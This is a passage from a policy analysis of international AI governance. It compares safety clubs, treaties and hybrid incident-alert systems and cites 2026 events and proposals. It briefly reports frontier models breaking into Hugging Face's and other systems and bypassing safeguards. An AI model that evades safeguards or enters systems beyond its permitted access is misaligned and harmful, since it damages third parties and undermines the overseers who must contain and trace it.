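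The International Labour Organization shows that giving votes to non-government delegates can also work. Each member state sends four voting delegates: two from government, one representing employers and one representing workers. Employers' votes are easier to accept because workers, whom employers might harm, vote as well. AI bodies have given seats to companies such as Nvidia and Google, but no comparable seats to people AI might harm, such as translators, hospital patients or the owners of hacked websites.

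### When results can make up for a missing seat

Defenders of small clubs reply that outsiders benefit too. If ten institutes find a way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, people in the other 158 countries are safer even though they had no say. Those people could all be worse off if countries instead took three years to agree on the same safeguard in an open meeting.

This argument is strong when the club prevents a harm that nearly everyone fears and its members bear the burden themselves, and weaker when outsiders bear part of it. Suppose a serious AI attack would do 1,000 units of harm to a country, and a club's rule halves the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The country gains an expected 10 units a year without a seat in the club. But if the rule also delays its access to a model worth 15 units a year, the country is 5 units a year worse off, and its government has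 good reason to ask who chose the rule.

Governments will also disagree about the 2% yearly chance of an attack. A government that puts it at 0.2% would expect a gain of only 1 from halving it. A club cannot settle this disagreement by pointing to its own success, because a year without an attack is consistent with both estimates.

Outsiders may also fear different harms. A club that tested a model only in English, for example, could declare it safe for everyone when it is unsafe for millions of people who use it in Telugu or Farsi. Tanner and colleagues report that Western publics worry most about losing their jobs, which a club devoted to weapons and loss of control would not address.

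A club that relies on its results for acceptance by outsiders is in trouble when it fails. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a small group of mainly rich countries, could no longer claim that it was keeping the world's banks safe. In 2009 it expanded from 13 countries to 27 jurisdictions, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa. An AI club would do better to widen its support before a disaster, while it still has some choice about how to do it.

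The reply therefore works well for a shared test or a warning about a flaw, which outsiders can use or ignore. It works badly for restrictions on chips or model access, and worst for a decision to slow AI down, which could protect billions of people but also delay new medicines for them. The Financial Action Task Force faces complaints of unfairness for the same reason, since a few governments write rules that mainly burden others.

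### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What outsiders gain | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer seats | They hear the arguments and can object early | Small, if observers cannot block a decision | Members speak less freely |
| Published minutes | They learn the reasons for a decision | A few days of staff time per meeting | Small for summaries, larger for full transcripts |
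| Open accession | They can join once they meet known criteria | Rises with every new member | High, unless sensitive work stays in a smaller group |
| Shared testing capacity | They can check models themselves | Takes staff away from other work | Test questions may leak |
| Paid travel and staff | Poor countries can actually use their seats | Almost none | None |

Observer seats are easy to offer but can give outsiders little real say. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, does somewhat better through six regional groups, where its members discuss their work with authorities from about 70 other jurisdictions. The Network could discuss draft guidance with outsiders in the same way and give them four weeks to comment, which would add little delay. The World AI Cooperation Organization can also grant observer status to any state outside it, so the Network's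 members could follow its work with little effort.

Minutes should explain what members decided, why, and whether anyone disagreed, but they should not be a full transcript or include anything that would help an attacker. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage studied the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which agreed in 1993 to publish its transcripts after a five-year delay. Members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman. An AI institute that doubts a powerful member's test result might also keep quiet if it knew its words would be public.

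The Network could open accession by publishing a short technical standard, such as being able to run the tests in its guide and reproduce another member's result. Any state that met the standard could join the work on methods. China would certainly meet it, so the United States might reject the idea or stop sharing anything sensitive in full meetings. The Network could limit the damage by keeping confidential findings among institutes that have agreements with one another, as they largely do already.

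Shared testing capacity would probably win the most acceptance for the money, because it offers governments the skills they asked the UN for and makes everyone else safer. The Network's institutes could lend test software and computing time to countries without an institute and train a few of their people each year. Much of the work could be on open-weight models, which poorer countries are especially likely to use. Only a few cleared institutes could run the tests for biological weapons, so outsiders would still have to take some of the most important results on trust.

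These seats are of little use to governments that cannot afford to fill them. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund like the one that pays for experts from developing countries to take part in the UN's climate panel. If travel costs $20,000 per person per year, a club could bring two experts from each of 50 countries to its meetings for $2 million a year. The companies could easily pay that, but the governments should pay instead, because otherwise the outsiders would first encounter the club as guests of the firms it is supposed to check.

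## Deciding when to turn a club into a treaty body or to run both

Once outsiders rely on a club's rules, some will want a legal say in them, and the members will have to decide whether a treaty should take over the rules. They can make a treaty without converting the whole club. The treaty can adopt one finished rule, or it can bind states to follow technical work that the club continues to do.

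### Four paths

| Path | How it works | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A club stays a club | It gains members, staff and a charter, but no power to bind anyone | Financial Stability Board | A member can ignore its decisions |
| A club drafts rules and a treaty adopts them | Members try out a rule first, and states make it binding later | Financial Action Task Force | The treaty may come many years late |
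| A framework treaty, then protocols | States agree on aims and regular meetings, then negotiate binding duties one subject at a time | UN climate convention | The protocols may be weak or never come |
| A treaty delegates technical work to a club | States accept a general duty, and the club fills in the details | World Trade Organization and ISO | States are bound by details they do not control |

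The Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney compared to the proposed AI standards forum, shows how far a club can grow without a treaty. It began in 1999 as a forum of finance officials. In April 2009 the G20 leaders gave it a new name, more members and a stronger mandate, and in 2013 it became an association under Swiss law. Its members still have no legal duty to carry out its decisions.

The Financial Action Task Force published its recommendations in 1990, and 15 years later the Council of Europe opened a convention on money laundering that requires parties to take due account of them. The convention refers to the recommendations without copying them, so the task force could keep revising them. An AI treaty could refer to the Network's testing guide in the same way.

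Framework treaties vary widely in how quickly they lead to binding limits. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions took effect almost 13 years later, under the Kyoto Protocol. The ozone treaties took less than four years, partly because a few companies made most of the chemicals and were already developing substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute to sell. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes a framework treaty for AI with nine possible protocols. Maas and Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, would list the protocols and the dates for negotiating them in the framework itself, which would make it harder for states to stop after the easier step of agreeing on a framework.

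For the last path, Trager and colleagues point to ISO, whose voluntary standards influence regulation. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives such standards legal weight, because members must generally base their own technical rules on relevant international standards. When ISO revises a standard, this duty applies to the new version without ratification.

States can also follow several paths at once. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI to be governed by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies in which none has authority over the others. Some of their rules would eventually become binding law and others would stay voluntary. The drawback is forum shopping, where a government that dislikes one body's rules turns to another body or founds its own.

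### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The most prominent request for a new institution came on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Moldova, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kazakhstan. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 a day later, perhaps because the statement was still open for endorsement. Stanciuc also noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

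The Call makes three requests. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to expertise. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

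"Explore" is a weak verb, and the Call sets no date, defines no threshold and does not say whether the institution would need a treaty. It also asks companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, though only governments can make a test mandatory. Still, the power to convene states is a modest and useful idea. It would commit nobody to a pause, but it would make someone responsible for calling a meeting, and most AI clubs have no one with that job.

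The hard part would be deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic and METR had the same evidence and still disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached an early warning level. An institution that waited for the developer to announce that a model had crossed a threshold could easily meet too late, so it would need its own access to the models or a rule that any two institutes could call a meeting.

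Only five of the 20 countries that signed the Call that autumn signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, while Britain, France and Japan signed the Declaration but not the Call. Those three may have objected to a new institution, or only to joining somebody else's initiative. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a largely Chinese group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued for a framework centred on the United Nations, so China's absence does not show that Chinese experts oppose a UN body.

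### What the great powers said at the UN

The UN Security Council discussed AI and international security on 23 September. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licences for frontier AI.

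The scientist and the two executives agreed with each other more than the governments did. France, which chaired the meeting, wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the US representative, Michael Kratsios, said fast progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls. China called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and safety. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China's position as a call for shared governance, in contrast to the US rejection of international controls. The Council does not appear to have adopted any text. All four countries have a veto, so a plan that needs the Council's approval would have little chance at present.

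Incident reporting is the only subject on which the scientist and a leading executive asked for much the same thing, and the Call asks governments for it too. The United States and China had also just promised each other a channel for reporting incidents.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Three weeks before the Security Council met, G20 innovation ministers agreed on a statement about emerging technologies that covers pro-innovation policy, skills, intellectual property, standards and investment in supply chains, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026) notes that the United States championed the text, which favours "flexible governance" and warns against strict rules, and that China also signed it. The statement shows that the G20 can get both countries to agree on AI,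 at least when the text requires very little of them.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and wants to use it for something more demanding. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read part of a letter from the AI Security Institute to a parliamentary committee. The institute wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development, but that how far it will go is highly uncertain (passage reproduced in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

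Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

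The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's expertise. The second and third guardrails could become precise duties fairly easily. The first would require something that nobody can yet guarantee for the most capable models, and the fourth is closer to an aspiration than a rule.

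According to Politico's analysis, as summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. The analogy is imperfect because banks had already failed and every member was losing money when Brown's G20 strengthened the Financial Stability Board.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, advises that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. That is right for any guardrail that slows developers down, but Britain could begin the second and third with fewer countries. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published in February, argued that smaller and regional gatherings were a better prospect than very large summits.

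Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law. This avoids a law that the compact would soon contradict. But Britain will be asking the other 20 members to act on rules that no British developer has to follow, and if the compact fails, Britain will have lost a year on its own law as well. A short bill that required incident reports and left the definitions to later regulations would avoid most of that risk.

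### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose going directly to a conditional AI safety treaty that would leave most decisions to a club of AI safety institutes. The institutes would set a threshold of computing power and revise it as methods improve. Public institutes would test every model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to pause its development. The treaty would ideally cover military projects too. Unlike some rival proposals, it would make no exception for an international research laboratory.

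The trigger for a pause is ambiguous in a way that could decide the treaty's effect. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause applies only if they "determine" that it does. For many frontier models, the institutes could do neither. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the British institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Almost every frontier project would stop if models had to be certified safe to continue, but almost none would if the institutes had to prove danger.

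Imperfect tests complicate the second reading. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 models above the threshold are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It would flag about 14 models, of which 4 or 5 would be dangerous. A government told to pause all 14 would know that about two-thirds of the pauses were unnecessary, but not which ones. The treaty would therefore need a step between the test and the pause, such as 30 days of closer study during which the developer could not train the model further.

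The institutes would also have to trust one another. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. American officials would then test most of the leading models, and everyone else would have to accept their findings. In early 2025 China had no single official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations with the same functions.

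Scholefield and colleagues review proposals from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, from Tolga Bilge, from Trager and colleagues, and from the campaign group PauseAI. The last column uses the same Nvidia H100 chip speed as the earlier estimate for treaty inspectors, 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Threshold in operations | Who proposed it | H100 chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
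| 10^23 | Bilge | About 100 |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | About 1,000 |
| 10^25 | PauseAI (the EU's AI Act uses the same figure) | About 10,000 |

The lowest threshold would cover a hobbyist with a single chip, so the institutes would spend their time on thousands of harmless models. The highest would cover only organisations with a large data centre, but it would soon be too high. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations would need only about 10^24 two years later. The institutes would then have to lower the threshold and audit many more developers, or leave equally capable models unaudited.

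Experts also disagree about what computing power to count. Some would include only what a developer uses in the first stage of training, while others would add what it uses to improve the model afterwards or to run it. A company could move work from a stage that counts to one that does not. The treaty would work better if it also covered any developer whose model matched the leading ones on agreed tests, however little computing power the developer had used.

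### Is it too early to found institutions?

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks that most of this work is premature. Before a crisis, he argues, the United States wants little from other countries on AI, both great powers guard their models too closely to accept checks, and smaller countries have no leverage. Governments also disagree about how important AI is and change their minds as it advances. A deal that officials negotiate while they see AI as a consumer issue will not survive once their leaders see it as a military one. Within AI policy, he cites the EU's AI Act, which nearly failed when the subject became politically important halfway through.

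Leicht's historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Four years after the First World War, the victors were still racing to build warships, although everyone knew how expensive the race was. They stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht concludes that researchers should prepare for such moments by writing short, separate proposals that leaders can adopt at short notice in a crisis meeting.

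The events of 2026 support much of this. The US-China incident channel is narrow and bilateral, as he predicted, and the Call for Control cites recent cases of AI systems bypassing safeguards and entering other people's systems. Governments responded to an incident by issuing statements instead of creating an institution.

The naval example is a weaker guide to timing. A battleship took years to build, and anyone could count the battleships in a harbour, so four wasted years cost the victors mostly money. At the UN panel's estimated rate, the task capacity of AI agents would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. States might also have no chance to negotiate after the crisis. A stolen model cannot be recalled, and a government that believes its rival caused the incident may retaliate before talks begin.

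For these reasons, Chatham House (2026) recommended in March that governments prepare for an AI crisis now by setting up diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War's "red phones", networks of experts and better ways for companies to inform governments. It also recommended building crisis coordination into existing industry bodies. Very little of this requires a treaty, so Leicht could accept most of it.

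Two past crises suggest that how quickly governments can agree a treaty after a crisis depends most on whether a draft already exists. After Chernobyl, government experts wrote the nuclear notification convention in about four weeks because they could work from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in January 1985. Few governments had shown much interest in making those guidelines binding before the accident. Governments had no comparable draft of a general pandemic treaty when Covid-19 appeared. They agreed to negotiate one in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025. The pandemic treaty was also much more ambitious, so the lack of a draft explains only some of the difference in speed.

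Leicht is therefore probably right that a large AI institution would fail if governments founded it now, but that is no reason for clubs to wait. A draft that people have already used is much more useful in a crisis than an unused one, because its faults have had time to show. The nuclear guidelines and the pandemic also suggest keeping the first treaty small.

### Do clubs lead to treaties or replace them?

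A club can make a treaty easier to negotiate by writing and testing the text, but it can also make a treaty seem unnecessary. Both effects appear in a simple example with invented numbers, where a treaty prevents more harm than a club but is harder to negotiate.

| Choice | Harm prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty alone | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Club alone | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Club, then a treaty negotiated from scratch | 12 | 8 | 4 |
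| Club, then a treaty based on the club's text | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Once the club exists, a new treaty adds only 5 units of protection. If the treaty still costs 6, governments will stop at the club, even though they would have done better with a treaty from the start. If the club's work halves that cost to 3, they will go on to the treaty and get the best result. Starting with a club is therefore worthwhile if it saves more in treaty negotiations than the club costs, and if the treaty's remaining cost is lower than the value of the protection it still adds.

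Outside AI, the Basel Committee, the Financial Action Task Force and the Missile Technology Control Regime have all lasted for more than 35 years without becoming treaty bodies. For the first two, this is partly a sign of success, since national laws and worried banks already do what a treaty would do. By contrast, governments turned a voluntary scheme that let countries refuse imports of dangerous chemicals, begun by two UN bodies in 1989, into the Rotterdam Convention in 1998. Exporters and customs officers had used the procedure for years by the time the convention entered into force in 2004.

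There are already some signs that AI clubs are reducing demand for binding rules. When President Trump signed the White House accord with six companies, he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Britain's decision to put the Manchester Compact before its own law could also weaken demand at home if the compact takes longer than planned. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn of two related dangers: competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split standards, and new mechanisms such as the UN scientific panel could lack substance.

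Hollowness seems the more serious danger for frontier safety. A weak club does the most harm when the public thinks it is working, because nobody then asks for anything stronger. Founders can reduce this danger by including a review date and a test in the club's founding text. For example, members could promise to begin treaty talks after two years unless an independent reviewer finds that most of them have kept the club's commitment. They could still ignore that promise, but only publicly.

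### An international alert for serious AI incidents

An alert for serious incidents is a good case for comparing clubs with treaty bodies, because Bengio, Altman, the Call for Control and the Manchester Compact all propose some version of it. Suppose a frontier model breaks into computers in several countries. The alert has to reach the people who can stop the model, protect the victims and assure other governments that nobody ordered an attack. Figures marked with an asterisk are invented for illustration.

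| | Club | Treaty duty | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | AI safety institutes, leading developers and equivalent Chinese bodies, by invitation | Any state that ratifies | Any state that ratifies a short treaty; institutes and developers run a common alert desk |
| Trigger | A model enters outside systems without permission, or someone steals a frontier model | The same events, defined in the treaty | The same events, defined in an annex that the institutes can revise every 3 months* |
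| Deadline | 12 hours* from discovery, to all members at once | 24 hours* from company to government, then 24 hours* from government to treaty body | 12 hours* from company to desk; 48 hours* for the state to confirm |
| Confidentiality | Members may use an alert only for safety and security | The treaty body needs the reporting state's consent to publish | Basic facts go to everyone at risk; technical details go only to those who need them |
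| Penalty | Other members name the company that reported late | National fines, and a formal finding against a state that hid an incident | The same, and the state loses its vote on the annex for a year* |
| Likely point of failure | The member with the worst incident says nothing | The treaty arrives late, or a government calls the incident a matter of national security | The desk and the governments each assume that the other has warned the victims |

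The club could start within weeks, and its warnings would travel fastest because engineers at different companies could contact each other without going through two governments. But it could not reach a developer that refused to join, and its penalty would be little more than embarrassment. The treaty would cover every developer in the states that ratified it, but it would add a step to each warning and make the definition of an incident very hard to change.

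In every version, the first message should briefly state what kind of system is involved, which targets it is attacking, how to recognise it, whether it is still running and whether a government ordered it. A company can answer most of these questions before it understands the cause, and a government could send the message without naming the developer. Near misses that never leave the test environment should go to a separate confidential system, or the desk will receive so many alerts that people stop reading them.

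Withholding warnings from a member would be a bad penalty, even though warnings are the obvious members-only benefit to take away. An attack could spread through an unwarned hospital to members that followed the rules. A member that reports late should lose votes, reputation or money but keep getting warnings.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that the alert should help trace attacks to their source, as well as speed up reporting. A 12-hour reporting deadline would have saved very little time, because most of the delay came before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 19 or 20 July. An alert desk could shorten that delay by letting victims raise an alert and then sending every developer a trace request, with 24 hours* to search its records and reply. If the search had worked, OpenAI might have known by 14 or 15 July that its models were responsible. It might also have missed the connection,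 as it had missed earlier signs.

Trace requests also make silence riskier. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to disclose a breach, a 20% chance of discovery was too low to make it disclose without a fine. If the chance is above one in three, the company loses less by disclosing, even with no fine. If trace requests and outside assessors could raise the chance to 50%, the company would lose 15 on average by staying silent, compared with 10 by disclosing. A well-run club might therefore get honest reports from companies that treaty lawyers would expect to stay silent.

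Companies will still hesitate to send alerts if an alert can lead straight to a shutdown. The US government switched off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 over a reported safeguard flaw, so developers know that such reports can lose them revenue. In the hybrid's treaty, states could promise not to restrict a model solely because its developer sent an alert, unless the model is still causing harm. Members of a club could make the same promise, but governments would find it easier to ignore.

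The hybrid is the best of the three designs, provided that members first set up the desk, with the Network's institutes, the leading developers and a contact point in China. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would require about ten staff, or roughly $2 million a year at $200,000 each*. After a year of real alerts and unannounced drills, members would know which definitions caused arguments and who answered calls. They could then write a treaty of a few pages that made states responsible for their developers' reports and for answering trace requests.

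The drills matter most for detecting the weakness that only the hybrid has. Each drill should end with a call to whoever is playing the victim, to check that someone delivered the warning. If the warning often hasn't arrived, a treaty will not fix the problem.

### Signs that it is time to formalise, or too early

Several developments would suggest that a club's rule is ready for a treaty:

- Members have stopped arguing about what the rule should say and argue only about who is following it.
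- Everyone agrees that a member has broken the rule, and nothing happens.
- Most members have already written the rule into national law, so ratification would change little at home.
- The work needs powers that a club cannot give, such as legal protection for inspectors who cross borders or a right to enter a site.
- Outsiders ask to join on condition that the largest member also binds itself.
- A change of government in one important country would probably end the arrangement.

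The opposite signs are just as easy to observe:

- Two competent institutes test the same model and would give their governments different advice.
- Negotiators can agree on the text only if they leave "incident", "threshold" or "unacceptable risk" undefined.
- Members have had to rewrite the rule's main terms, and not just its technical limits, more than once in the past year.
- The supporters of a new institution cannot name the first decision it would make.
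- Fewer countries would ratify than already follow the rule voluntarily, and those that dropped out would include the United States or China.
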